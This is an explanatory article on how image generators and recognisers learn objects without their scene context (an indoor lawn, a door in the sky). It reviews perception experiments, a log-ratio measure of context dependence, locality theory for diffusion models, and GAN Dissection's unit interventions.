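# Concepts that neural networks learn without context, and how to detect them

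## Objects, scenes and the relations between them

A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from a large set of examples, in this case pictures, might generate a living room with grass growing out of the floor. The blades may have the right colour and thickness, and a viewer who saw only that patch would find nothing odd in it. The network has learned what grass looks like, but it has not learned, or does not apply, the fact that grass grows on open ground.

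An object's context is everything else in the scene: the setting, the neighbouring objects, and the object's position, support and relative size. A scene relation is a regularity that links an object to its context. A model has learned a concept without context when it can draw or recognise the object but does not apply one or more of the object's scene relations. Checking the object's appearance will not reveal this gap, because the object can look right even when a relation is missing.

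### Five relations

Long before image generators existed, psychologists identified what there is to learn about objects beyond their appearance. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed that five relations distinguish a well-formed scene from a collection of unrelated objects. Their running example was a fire hydrant, but grass and doors illustrate the relations equally well.

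- Support: most objects rest on a surface. A door hanging in the air above a lawn breaks this relation.
- Interposition: an opaque object hides what stands behind it. A closed wooden door with the bricks of the wall running visibly across it breaks this one.
- Probability: objects turn up in some scenes and not in others. Grass on a living-room floor is the violation described above.
- Position: an object that belongs in a scene still belongs only in certain spots. Houses have front doors, but not in the roof.
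- Size: objects have familiar sizes relative to one another. A front door that reaches only to the knees of the person beside it is wrong, however well drawn.

Support and Interposition are physical relations. A program could in principle detect a gap under a door without recognizing the door. The other three are semantic, because judging whether an object is too small or in the wrong room requires knowing what it is. Biederman and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not clean, since a balloon may float and a sofa may not, so even Support ultimately depends on what the object is. *Prediction of Scene Plausibility* (2022), a study of simulated rooms, makes a similar distinction between floating or intersecting objects, which make a scene impossible, and its other changes, which may only make it improbable. Indoor grass is improbable but physically possible, so a test for it has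 to rely on how often such things occur.

Biederman and colleagues report that several years of discussion produced no acceptable sixth relation. The most frequent candidate was an object turned upside down, which they treat as a change to the object's own features. They claim that a scene that breaks none of the five relations will not look anomalous, but this does not indicate what the scene depicts.

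### What a broken relation costs a human viewer

People apply these relations so quickly that a violation makes the object harder to see. In the main experiment of Biederman and colleagues, 96 students looked at drawings of kitchens, streets, farms and other settings for 150 milliseconds each, too briefly for a second eye movement. Each viewer first read the name of an object, then saw the drawing, then saw a dot marking one spot, and answered whether the named object had been there. Viewers missed the object 24.9% of the time when it was in normal relations to the scene, and 45.0% of the time when it broke one to three relations.

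The drop in detectability varied a good deal from relation to relation. The table below gives d′, a standard measure of detectability that compares correct "yes" answers with false alarms, which are "yes" answers when some other object had been at the spot. A d′ of zero means viewers could not tell the two situations apart. The values are corrected for the object's size, its distance from the centre of gaze and how much nearby contours camouflaged it.

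| Relation broken | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 1.70 |
| Interposition | 13% | 1.77 |
| Probability | 15% | 1.42 |
| Support | 16% | 1.24 |
| Position | 17% | 1.05 |
| Size | 27% | 0.61 |

A wrong size impaired performance the most, and an improbable position impaired it more than an improbable scene did. Interposition violations had no effect. In a second experiment, 48 viewers judged directly whether the object broke any relation. They caught 88% of violations overall but missed Interposition violations far more often than the others, so a quick look by a person is a poor way to check for errors such as a wall running through a door.

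Viewers may have seen the objects but guessed "no" whenever something looked off. Biederman and colleagues answer that such guessing should also have lowered the false alarm rate, which instead rose by 2.7 percentage points. This answer works well for Size but less well for the other conditions, because the table shows a marked rise for single violations only in the Size condition, and the rate barely moved for Probability. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, still described it as an open debate whether a fitting scene helps people see an object or decide what they saw. Some later evidence suggests that it helps them see the object. *Object Vision in a Structured World* reviews an experiment with continuous flash suppression, which uses flickering patterns to keep a picture out of awareness for a while. Observers detected a lamp above a table sooner than a lamp below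 one, even though the task did not require them to recognise either object.

Newer experiments with more realistic pictures gave similar results to those with drawings. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a 3D simulator to break one relation at a time in household scenes, lifting objects off their surfaces, moving them to unlikely places or enlarging them two to four times. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for the marked object. Each change reduced accuracy, including enlargement, even though larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

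The same paper reports how accurately people named objects that were cut out of photographs and pasted into others. For objects about two degrees of visual angle across, people named 66.8% correctly in the original photograph, 48.6% after pasting into a congruent (fitting) setting and 22.3% after pasting into an incongruent one. For the largest objects, the figures were 88.7%, 70.7% and 59.0%. Pasting into a congruent setting lowered accuracy by about 18 points at both sizes, so comparing an incongruent paste with an untouched photograph wrongly attributes the effect of pasting to the setting.

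People lose accuracy on misplaced objects when they see a scene only at a glance, so losing some accuracy does not by itself make a machine defective. It matters how much accuracy the machine loses and which violations cause the loss.

### Models that recognise and models that draw

Five types of model recur in work on this subject, and scene relations enter each of them differently.

An image classifier scores an image for each label on a fixed list, such as "cow" or "beach", but doesn't indicate where in the image anything is. Training rewards the right label regardless of which part of the image the evidence came from, so the classifier can learn to use a meadow as evidence for a cow.

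A detector returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. It can miss an object or report one that is absent. Researchers can also use the boxes to count how often objects appear in different positions across a large collection of pictures.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training continues until the generated images look realistic. The generators most relevant here each learned a single type of scene, such as churches or living rooms. A unit in these generators is one channel of a layer, with a value at each position of the image grid. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that individual units of a church generator draw grass, trees or domes, and that forcing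 door units on adds doors to buildings but typically not to sky or trees.

A diffusion model is trained to estimate the random noise mixed into pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. In text-to-image systems, a written prompt guides each step. The procedure doesn't specify objects or the relations between them, so the model has to learn both from the pictures.

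A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. It can name an object, describe a room or answer whether anything in a picture is out of place, so researchers also use such models to evaluate images automatically. The way a model tends to use context affects these evaluations.

### A measure of dependence on context

Whether a model has learned a relation is a matter of degree, and a ratio of two probabilities captures the degree:

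context dependence = log₂ [ p(object at this place, given the scene) / p(object at this place) ]

The numerator is the rate at which the object appears at that place in scenes of one type, and the denominator is the rate across all scenes. If the type of scene makes no difference, the two rates are equal and the logarithm is zero. The logarithm is positive if the object appears there more often in that type of scene than across all scenes, and negative if it appears less often.

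For example, suppose grass covers the bottom centre of 20% of all photographs in a mixed collection, 80% of photographs of parks and 0.1% of photographs of living rooms. Parks then score log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2, and living rooms score log₂(0.001/0.2), about −7.6. Now suppose a generator also draws grass at the bottom centre in 20% of its pictures. If it does so in 20% of its living rooms, its score for living rooms is zero, and it has learned grass without context. If it does so in 2% of them, the score is about −3.3, so it has learned only part of the relation.

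A score near zero for an object is a sign of a problem only if the same object scores far from zero in real images. Many objects really don't depend on their setting, and a model is right to treat them that way.

Without the reference to a place, the log of the ratio is pointwise mutual information (PMI). Multiplying top and bottom by the probability of the scene gives the usual form, log [p(object, scene) / (p(object) p(scene))]. This version captures Probability, and the reference to a place adds Position. Capturing Support and Size requires a more detailed event, such as "a door whose lower edge touches the ground".

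Simply counting how often an object occurs in a scene would miss objects that are typical of the scene but rare in it, so a ratio is used instead. Greene gives the example of a sand castle, which experimenters had chosen as the object that fits a beach, even though most beaches have none. Sand castles are rare on beaches but far rarer everywhere else, so their ratio is high.

The PMI of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity, because its formula takes the logarithm of zero. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses PMI to find objects that would be plausible in a picture but are absent from it, and sets the value to zero for such pairs. This is harmless there because the method discards negative values anyway. In a search for misplaced objects it would be a serious mistake, because a pair that never occurs in reality would get the same score as an unrelated pair. It is better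 to estimate an upper limit for the pair's true rate. If 1,000 photographs of living rooms contain no grass at the bottom centre, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which puts the score in the example above below about −6.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, divide PMI by −log p(object, scene), which confines it to the range from −1 to 1. They ran a detector over about 1.8 million photographs to compute this score for 80 object classes and 365 types of scene. Pizza scores +0.87 with pizzerias, roughly zero with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. Tables built from five other detectors' output correlated with this one at between 0.68 and 0.78, which is fairly high, but the choice of detector could still affect the scores. For example, a detector that misses cows on beaches will make the association between cows and beaches look weaker than it is.

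### Three cases that look alike

A strange picture, or a wrong answer about one, can come from a concept learned without context, from the opposite failure, or from no failure at all.

An image generator that has learned a concept without context puts the object in the wrong place without being asked to. *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (2023) catalogued generated pictures with objects in the wrong location or hanging in mid-air for no reason. These examples don't show how often the failure happens, and generators have changed a great deal since. An image recogniser with the same gap might label a shaggy green rug "grass" because it matched the texture without using the sofa standing on the rug as evidence. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that context helps computer vision systems avoid both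 false detections and misses.

A model may also contain an association without applying it. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, showed two vision-language models a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight scenes it came from. The models chose correctly 58.6% and 53.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. They have clearly learned which objects go with which scenes, but the experiment did not test whether they use that information when an object appears in the wrong scene.

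In a context shortcut, the model identifies an object from its setting rather than from the object itself. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the best-known example. A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

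Those are single photographs, chosen to make a point. The systematic part of the study used automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. A classifier misclassified 19.1% of images from camera locations it had trained on and 41.0% of those from new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. So reliance on background can hardly be the whole explanation. Lighting and viewpoint also change with location.

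Tests with transplanted objects can tell the two failures apart because they keep the object's pixels fixed and change only the setting. A model that relies on a shortcut changes its answer when it should not, while one that has learned the concept without context keeps its answer even when the setting should matter, as with the green rug. In terms of the log-ratio, the shortcut makes the model's output depend on the scene more strongly than the real objects do, and the missing relation makes it depend on the scene less. A single model can have both problems with different objects, so an average over many objects may hide them.

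The remaining case is an odd scene that somebody asked for. Given the prompt "a living room with a lawn for a floor", a generator should draw grass indoors instead of carpet. A faulty model given the prompt "a living room" may produce an identical picture, so a checker needs the prompt to tell whether the grass is an error. The request suspends only one relation, though. The lawn should still lie on the floor, disappear behind the legs of the sofa and stay shorter than the coffee table.

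## How learning from small patches puts objects in wrong places

An image generator might draw an unrequested lawn in a living room because it computes each part of the picture from a small area around that part. The grass then matches the wall directly above it, but the ceiling is too far away to affect it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) turns this idea into formulas that predict individual generated pictures. The theory covers diffusion models built from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. It was developed to explain how such models produce anything new, but the mechanism it describes allows wrong combinations of familiar parts as readily as sensible ones.

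### Why a perfectly trained model could only copy

Training a diffusion model on a picture at noise level v multiplies each pixel value by a and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance v, where a² + v = 1. The picture is intact at v = 0 and pure noise at v = 1. Generation lowers v in steps, and each step requires the score, which is the direction that increases the noisy picture's probability fastest (the gradient of the log-probability).

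For a finite training set, the score has an exact formula:

score = (1/v) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (a · training image i − current image)

Every training image pulls the current image towards a shrunken copy of itself, and the weight wᵢ sets the strength of the pull:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2v) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / 2v)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the current image and the shrunken training image i, measured over all pixels. The weight is the probability that the current image is a noisy copy of training image i.

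The weights become more lopsided as the noise falls. If the squared distance to the nearest training image is 1 less than the squared distance to the next nearest, the nearest image has about 2.7 times the weight of the other at v = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at v = 0.05. The pull toward the nearest image also shortens the distance to it, which raises its weight further. By the end, one training image has all the weight and the generated picture is a copy of it.

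A model that learned the exact score could therefore never draw anything new. Real diffusion models sometimes copy training pictures, but they also produce many pictures that are very different from any of them. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that this originality must come from errors in the score, and look for errors that would still produce sensible pictures.

### What locality and translation equivariance change

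Convolutional networks have two properties that prevent them from learning the exact score. The first is locality, which means that the output at a pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood, here called the window. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Because the network applies the same filters everywhere, it is translation equivariant and has no information about where a pixel lies in the image.

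Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible approximation to the score, in terms of mean squared error, under each restriction. Equivariance alone achieves little, because the model can then only produce training images shifted sideways, up or down. Locality changes much more. The local score at a pixel x is

score at x = (1/v) · Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (a · training image i at x − current image at x)

This is almost the same as the exact formula, except that each pixel x has its own weights wᵢ(x), computed from a distance that counts only the pixels inside the window around x. At each step, two pixels whose windows do not overlap don't influence each other, so the left side of the picture can converge on one training photograph while the right side converges on another.

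With both restrictions in place, the sum runs over every patch from every position in every training image. A patch in the top left of the new picture can then come to match a patch from the bottom right of an old one, and the result is a mosaic of training patches. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, each pixel of the new picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles that pixel's surroundings.

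The simplest illustration uses a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A model that uses the exact score can only reproduce those two images. A model that uses a local score with a window of 3 × 3 pixels can also produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size. Many patches in these images contain both colours, although no training patch does.

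Image borders restore some of the missing information about position. Convolutional networks usually treat the area outside the image as zeros, so a window that extends over the edge contains a strip of zeros. Under the theory, a patch at an edge then converges only on training patches at the same distance from that edge, and a patch in a corner converges only on training patches from the same position. Interior patches still converge on training patches from anywhere in the interior.

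### A living room with a lawn

A one-dimensional example shows how an indoor lawn can satisfy these restrictions. Suppose a training set has two columns of eight cells, listed from top to bottom. CCWWWFFF is a room with a ceiling, a wall and a floor, and SSWWWGGG is an outdoor view with sky, a wall and grass. The column CCWWWGGG would be a room with a lawn for a floor. Assume for simplicity that a model accepts a column if every window in it occurs somewhere in the training set.

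| Window length | Windows in CCWWWGGG | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | CCW, CWW, WWW, WWG, WGG, GGG | none |
| 4 | CCWW, CWWW, WWWG, WWGG, WGGG | none |
| 5 | CCWWW, CWWWG, WWWGG, WWGGG | CWWWG |

A window of three or four cells allows the indoor lawn, but a window of five rules it out, because five cells are just enough to include the ceiling, the wall and the grass, and CWWWG never occurs in training. If the top and bottom of the column are determined independently, grass will be at the bottom of half the generated columns with a ceiling and half of all generated columns. The log-ratio for grass given a ceiling is then log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0, so this miniature generator has learned grass without context.

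Borders don't prevent this error, because grass belongs at the bottom of a column just as a floor does. They do exclude some absurd columns, such as one with grass in all eight cells, which a window of three would otherwise accept. But even a model with full information about position would accept the lawn if its window were short, so locality alone is enough to produce the error. Equivariance matters for a different error, in which the grass appears at the wrong height.

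The rule in this example is stricter than Kamb and Ganguli's theorem, which concerns only the centre of each window. The closest training windows to CWWWG are CWWWF and SWWWG, which both have wall at the centre, so the theorem still permits the lawn with a window of five cells. If all mismatched cells count equally and the borders are visible, it permits the lawn for windows up to nine cells wide. At eleven, the surroundings of the second ceiling cell match the two training columns equally well, and the cell no longer converges to ceiling. The window may therefore have to be much wider than the wall to rule out the error.

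### How well the theory fits

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving its formulas and the trained networks the same starting noise and comparing the resulting pictures. They used a ResNet with eight convolutional layers and a U-Net, which also processes the image at reduced resolutions. Each row of the table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, where r² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual pixel values. The last column gives the r² for the exact score, which only copies training images.

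| Training pictures | Network | Local theory | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
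| Faces (CelebA) | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

These are close matches for formulas that require no training, but the theory doesn't predict the window size. Kamb and Ganguli fitted it to each trained network at each stage of generation. The window starts wide and shrinks to 3 × 3 pixels in the last few steps. The match also depends on how many steps the network takes to generate an image. With 20 steps instead of 150, the r² on CIFAR10 falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the ResNet and from 0.90 to 0.82 for the U-Net. Kamb and Ganguli know of no theoretical explanation for this.

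Position matters more in some datasets than in others. For the U-Net trained on faces, the theory fits better when patches keep their original positions than when it only uses borders, with an r² of 0.90 against 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that dataset, and the U-Net's reach covers the whole image, so it can locate each pixel relative to the borders. The ResNet's reach is at most 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the borders by joining opposite edges of the image, digit generators produced images closer to texture than to digits.

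The clothing generators also drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toe regions. The local theory produces the same mistakes when given the same noise. In roughly the last third of the generation process, the fitted windows are less than about five pixels wide, so areas further apart than that each turn into a leg, or don't, without information about how many legs the picture already has. The matching mistakes are good evidence for this mechanism in these networks, because the theory's formulas contain only the training patches and the window size.

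The theory treats an error within an object, such as a third trouser leg, the same as an error between an object and its setting, such as an indoor lawn. But none of these datasets tests relations between several objects in a room. The models are also tiny. Large text-to-image systems add attention, written prompts and a compressed representation of the image, so using these experiments to explain a lawn in a modern system's living room is an inference. Other generators may have safeguards that the theory leaves out, such as later layers that suppress a door in the sky, and rare concepts may come out badly for reasons unrelated to window size.

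### Does locality come from the network or from the pictures?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the limited reach of convolutional filters. This explanation fits their own U-Net poorly, because its reach covers the whole image and its effective window still shrinks. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that correlations between pixels in the training images cause locality. They studied the best possible linear denoiser, which removes noise by setting each output pixel to a fixed weighted sum of input pixels. It shows locality similar to that of deep networks, even though nothing in its form favours nearby pixels.

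Some standard algebra makes this plausible. For images with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ (the table of how pixels vary together), plus noise of variance σ², the best linear denoiser multiplies the noisy image by

A = Σ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This scales each principal component, a pattern in which pixels vary together, by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the variance of the component. In photographs, broad patterns such as a bright top and a dark bottom have large variances, and fine detail has small ones. Under heavy noise only the broad patterns survive, so each output pixel depends on a wide area. Under light noise every factor is close to 1, and each pixel depends mostly on itself. A window that shrinks during generation can therefore follow from the statistics of photographs, without any limit on the network's reach.

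If locality comes from the data, unusual datasets should also produce unusual windows. Lukoianov and colleagues report that on specialised datasets the patterns of dependence are drastically different and approximate the principal components. They used these findings to build a denoiser that matches a deep model's scores better than earlier hand-designed formulas did. They think the network's architecture mainly serves to capture the locality already present in the data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) accepts this account and proposes hiding parts of the images during training to suppress excessive correlations. If that works as intended, a developer can change a model's locality without changing its architecture.

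Architecture matters too. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that changing the number of channels in a network made its samples lose their sharpness, and that switching from zeros at the borders to joined edges also changed the samples. Neither dataset statistics nor locality alone can account for these differences. The explanations based on data and architecture are compatible, because the data can make nearby pixels the most useful ones while the architecture limits which of the remaining dependencies a model can learn. Extending a network's reach might therefore not be enough to prevent indoor lawns. If a dependence between ceiling and floor contributes little to the average training error, training does little to make the network use the extra reach.

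### The stage at which distant context matters

A model may need a wide window for only part of generation. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) argues that small local networks suffice early and late in generation, but that local denoising must fail during a short interval in between. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) connects that interval to the period when the picture's class, such as cat or dog, is determined.

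They divide the image into a patch A, a surrounding ring B and the remainder C. The conditional mutual information I(A; C | B) measures how much C still reveals about A once B is known. If it is zero, a window covering A and B loses nothing by leaving out C. In the ceiling and wall example, let A be the bottom of the column, B the wall and C the top. The wall is the same in both training columns, so it doesn't indicate which column it is in, but the top determines the bottom. If the two columns are equally common, the conditional mutual information is one bit.

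Now let S be the class of the image, here indoors or outdoors. Once S is known, the ceiling adds nothing to a prediction of the floor, because the class explains the link between them. Liu and colleagues assume that something similar holds, at least in part, for natural images: knowing the class removes at least a fraction α of the conditional mutual information at every noise level. From this they derive two limits, where the subscript t is the noise level and I(S; ·) is the information that a region carries about the class:

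α · Iₜ(A; C | B) ≤ Iₜ(S; ABC)

α · Iₜ(A; C | B) ≤ I₀(S; AB) − Iₜ(S; B)

Early in generation, noise hides the class even in the whole image, so the first limit is close to zero and distant context doesn't help. Late in generation, the ring alone may reveal as much about the class as the clean patch and ring together would. If so, the second limit is close to zero and distant context adds almost nothing new. Distant context can only matter in between, when the whole image reveals the class but the ring doesn't yet. A blank wall is a hard case because it never reveals the class, whereas in most living rooms a nearby skirting board or chair leg would identify the room.

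The proof depends on the assumption about α, and Liu and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for it in a large model. They restricted the interactions between distant parts of the image in Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image system, and measured how much its predictions changed on 64 scenes, each with a short, a medium and a long description. A description of about five words reduced the change by 20.7%, and one of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24.4%. So a prompt replaces some of the distant context, and a short one provides most of the benefit. But more than three quarters of the change remained in either case, and the experiment didn't test whether objects ended up in the right places.

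The assumption also fits errors like indoor lawns better than errors like extra legs. Liu and colleagues point out that some labels, such as the total number of objects, make distant regions more dependent on each other. For example, if the label is "two legs" and one leg is on the left, only one more can be on the right. A prompt that names the scene could therefore prevent an indoor lawn without preventing a third trouser leg.

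### What attention adds

Large image generators usually contain self-attention layers, in which every position receives a weighted average of information from all positions, with larger weights for more relevant ones. These layers violate the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli still compared their local theory with an existing U-Net that has such layers and was trained on CIFAR10, and the median r² was 0.77. They reused the window sizes fitted to the ResNet, so windows fitted to this U-Net might have given a higher r².

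The pictures fell into three rough groups. Some were incoherent and closely resembled the theory's mosaic, and others were coherent but resembled it very little. In the largest group, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, often by smoothing the background around it. A pixel-based r² can't show whether attention repaired any scene relations, since a picture can closely match the predicted colours and still contain a different object.

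*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, directly tested how attention affects consistency between distant parts of an image. The 2,048 training images were 4 × 4 pixels, divided into four blocks. Each image followed one of three colour schemes, such as one that paired red with green and yellow with blue, and every block contained one of the two pairs in that scheme. A model could draw four blocks that were each correct but mix schemes within the image, much as the indoor lawn combines two correct halves.

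A small convolutional model kept to one scheme in 10.88% of its images, compared with 5.38% for colour pairs assigned at random. Adding one attention layer before the final step raised this to 64.03%. In a simplified mathematical version, where each patch attends to only one other patch, Finn and colleagues found that attention pulls a patch towards training patches and towards agreement with related patches in the same image. The experiment shows that attention can carry the missing information over a distance but doesn't guarantee consistency, since more than a third of the images still mixed schemes even in this simple setting.

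Some systems may not need attention across the whole image. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still produced coherent images after its self-attention layers were limited to windows of 13 × 13 positions. It still isn't a small-window model in the theory's sense, because its network also works on coarser grids, where 13 positions span much more of the picture, and the prompt supplies information about the scene at every position.

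### Training a model to use its reach

A network that has access to the whole picture may still fail to use it. *Context Matters* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a small scale with masked image models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Like diffusion models, these models have attention layers that connect all the visible parts of an image. The 200 training images, created for the study, contained five kinds of shape. A yellow circle and a blue triangle always appeared together, and the other shapes were distractors. At test time, the model received one member of the pair and had to fill in the other.

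Zhong and colleagues compared two training objectives. The usual one hides random patches, which often leaves part of an object visible, so the model can fill in the rest from neighbouring pixels. Their alternative hides whole objects, so the model can only use the context. The model trained with random patches always left the missing partner's space empty, while the one trained with whole objects hidden recovered the partner in 93.25% of cases. The caption of the results table gives 100%, but the table itself lists 93.25%, which the discussion rounds to 93%.

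The large difference suggests that reach alone doesn't teach a model which objects belong together. But the first model may have learned more about the pair than the 0% suggests. Training with whole objects hidden also teaches a model that a hidden area contains an object, whereas a model trained on random patches is likely to predict plain background. The first model might therefore have learned that circles go with triangles and still left the space empty. A test that required both models to draw a shape, and measured only which shape they drew, would distinguish between the two explanations.

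## Switching on object units inside a generator

Some generators allow a more direct test of scene relations than filling in hidden parts of a picture. An experimenter can switch on the units for an object at a chosen place, then check whether the object appears in the finished picture. If switching on the door units by the same amount produces doors on walls but nothing in the sky, the generator applies a scene relation to doors. The generator may have learned grass without context if switching on the grass units produces grass everywhere.

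Bau and colleagues introduced this test in *GAN Dissection* and applied it to Progressive GANs, which generate 256 × 256 pixel images. Those generators are long outdated, but the logic of the test doesn't depend on them.

### Matching units to objects

A Progressive GAN turns 512 random numbers into a picture through 15 convolutional layers, starting on a coarse grid and repeatedly doubling the resolution. The door experiments intervene in layer 4, which has 512 units on a grid of 8 × 8 positions. Each position corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished picture.

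To find out which units go with which objects, Bau and colleagues ran a segmenter on the generated pictures. A segmenter is a network that labels every pixel with an object class, and this one had 336 object classes. For each unit, they enlarged the 8 × 8 grid of values to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where the value exceeded a threshold. They then compared the marked pixels with the pixels the segmenter had labelled as, say, tree. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

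IoU = (area both marked and labelled tree) / (area marked, labelled tree, or both)

Both areas are averages over many pictures. Suppose a unit marks 20% of all pixels, trees cover 15%, and 10% of pixels are in both groups. The IoU is then 10 / (20 + 15 − 10) = 0.4. Each pair of unit and class has its own threshold, which maximises the ratio of the mutual information between the marks and the labels to their joint entropy. This rules out thresholds so low that they mark everything or so high that they mark nothing, because such marks carry no information about trees.

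The matches are looser than a name like "sofa unit" suggests. Bau and colleagues present one unit as a good match for sofas with an IoU of 0.29, and another for dining tables with an IoU of 0.34. They accept any match with an IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75. People still mostly agree with the labels. In a living-room generator, human annotators described 201 of the 512 units consistently. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those 201, and a majority of raters accepted the label for 149 of them.

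A network could spread each concept over all its units, so single units need not match objects. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) compares the units of one layer in an image classifier with the axes produced by randomly rotating that layer. The rotation preserves all the layer's information but mixes its units together. The original units matched 72 concepts with an IoU above 0.04, while the rotated axes matched only 18.

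### Forcing units on and off

Overlap is only a correlation, because a unit could be active wherever trees appear without helping to draw them. Bau and colleagues therefore changed the units and let the rest of the network run as usual. Ablation forces the chosen units to zero. Insertion forces them to a constant k, which is each unit's average value at positions where the object appears, weighted by how much of the position the object covers. The average causal effect of a set of units on an object class is

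average causal effect = E[s(units forced on)] − E[s(units forced off)]

Here s is 1 where the segmenter finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over random pictures and over the positions of the intervention. If doors cover 12% of the tested area with the units on and 2% with them off, the effect is 0.10. Bau and colleagues also divide the effect by the object's usual share of the picture, so that rare objects such as doors can be compared with common ones such as buildings.

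Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead of trying them all, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a dial α between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention acts on it. If r is the unit's original value, the partial interventions are

ablated value = (1 − α) · r

inserted value = α · k + (1 − α) · r

They adjusted all 512 dials together by gradient descent to minimise

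−(average causal effect) + λ‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the overall size of the dial settings and λ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty turns down dials that contribute little. Each dial starts in proportion to its unit's IoU, so the search begins with the units that overlap the object best, and it ends by keeping the 20 largest dials and setting the others to zero.

Most positions in a church picture are useless for learning about doors, because no door will appear in most of the sky, grass or trees. The search therefore takes half its positions from those that already contain the object, and half from those that don't but would if all 512 units were set to k. When Bau and colleagues evaluated the finished set of units, they sampled positions uniformly.

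In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the method to classifiers. They also zeroed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a generator of church images. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building, which would mean that it represents Interposition in some form. But the later layers might instead have generated the wall only after the tree signal was removed, and the finished picture would look the same in either case.

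### Doors on buildings, and nowhere else

For the main context experiment, Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at single positions in pictures from the church generator. Doors appeared on buildings and matched the wall in orientation, size, material and style. Insertion worked well on brick and particularly well where there was already a window. Sometimes it only enlarged an existing door. At most positions nothing appeared, and no door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

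The 2020 follow-up repeated the test on a larger scale with two changes. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by IoU alone instead of by the search, and they set each unit's activation to a level it exceeds only 1% of the time. They tried this at every position in 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially over windows, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of choosing the units or one activation level.

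Of the five relations, the door units respond to Position, because a window marks a spot where a wall can have an opening. The doors also seem to satisfy Size, but Bau and colleagues judged this only by eye.

### Where the door disappears

A door signal inserted in the sky at layer 4 is missing from the final picture, so later layers must suppress it. Bau and colleagues traced the signal by inserting the door units at a sample of positions and measuring how much every later layer changed. They divided the change in each unit by that unit's average magnitude, so that layers with large values wouldn't dominate. The change grew with each layer until it peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky.

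They conclude that later layers can override a door that doesn't suit its surroundings. The tracing supports this only in part. The last few layers draw the pixels, so a visible door has to change them. A larger change in those layers near buildings therefore partly restates the result that doors appear there. The tracing also doesn't identify which layer makes the difference or what information that layer uses. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the work, still lists as unanswered why a door can't be inserted in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal.

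One possible explanation is that the intervention changes too little. At the chosen position, 492 of the 512 units keep their original values, and if that position is in the sky, those values represent sky. All the neighbouring positions also keep their values. The later layers therefore receive conflicting information about the position, most of which still indicates sky rather than a door.

### Objects that resist removal

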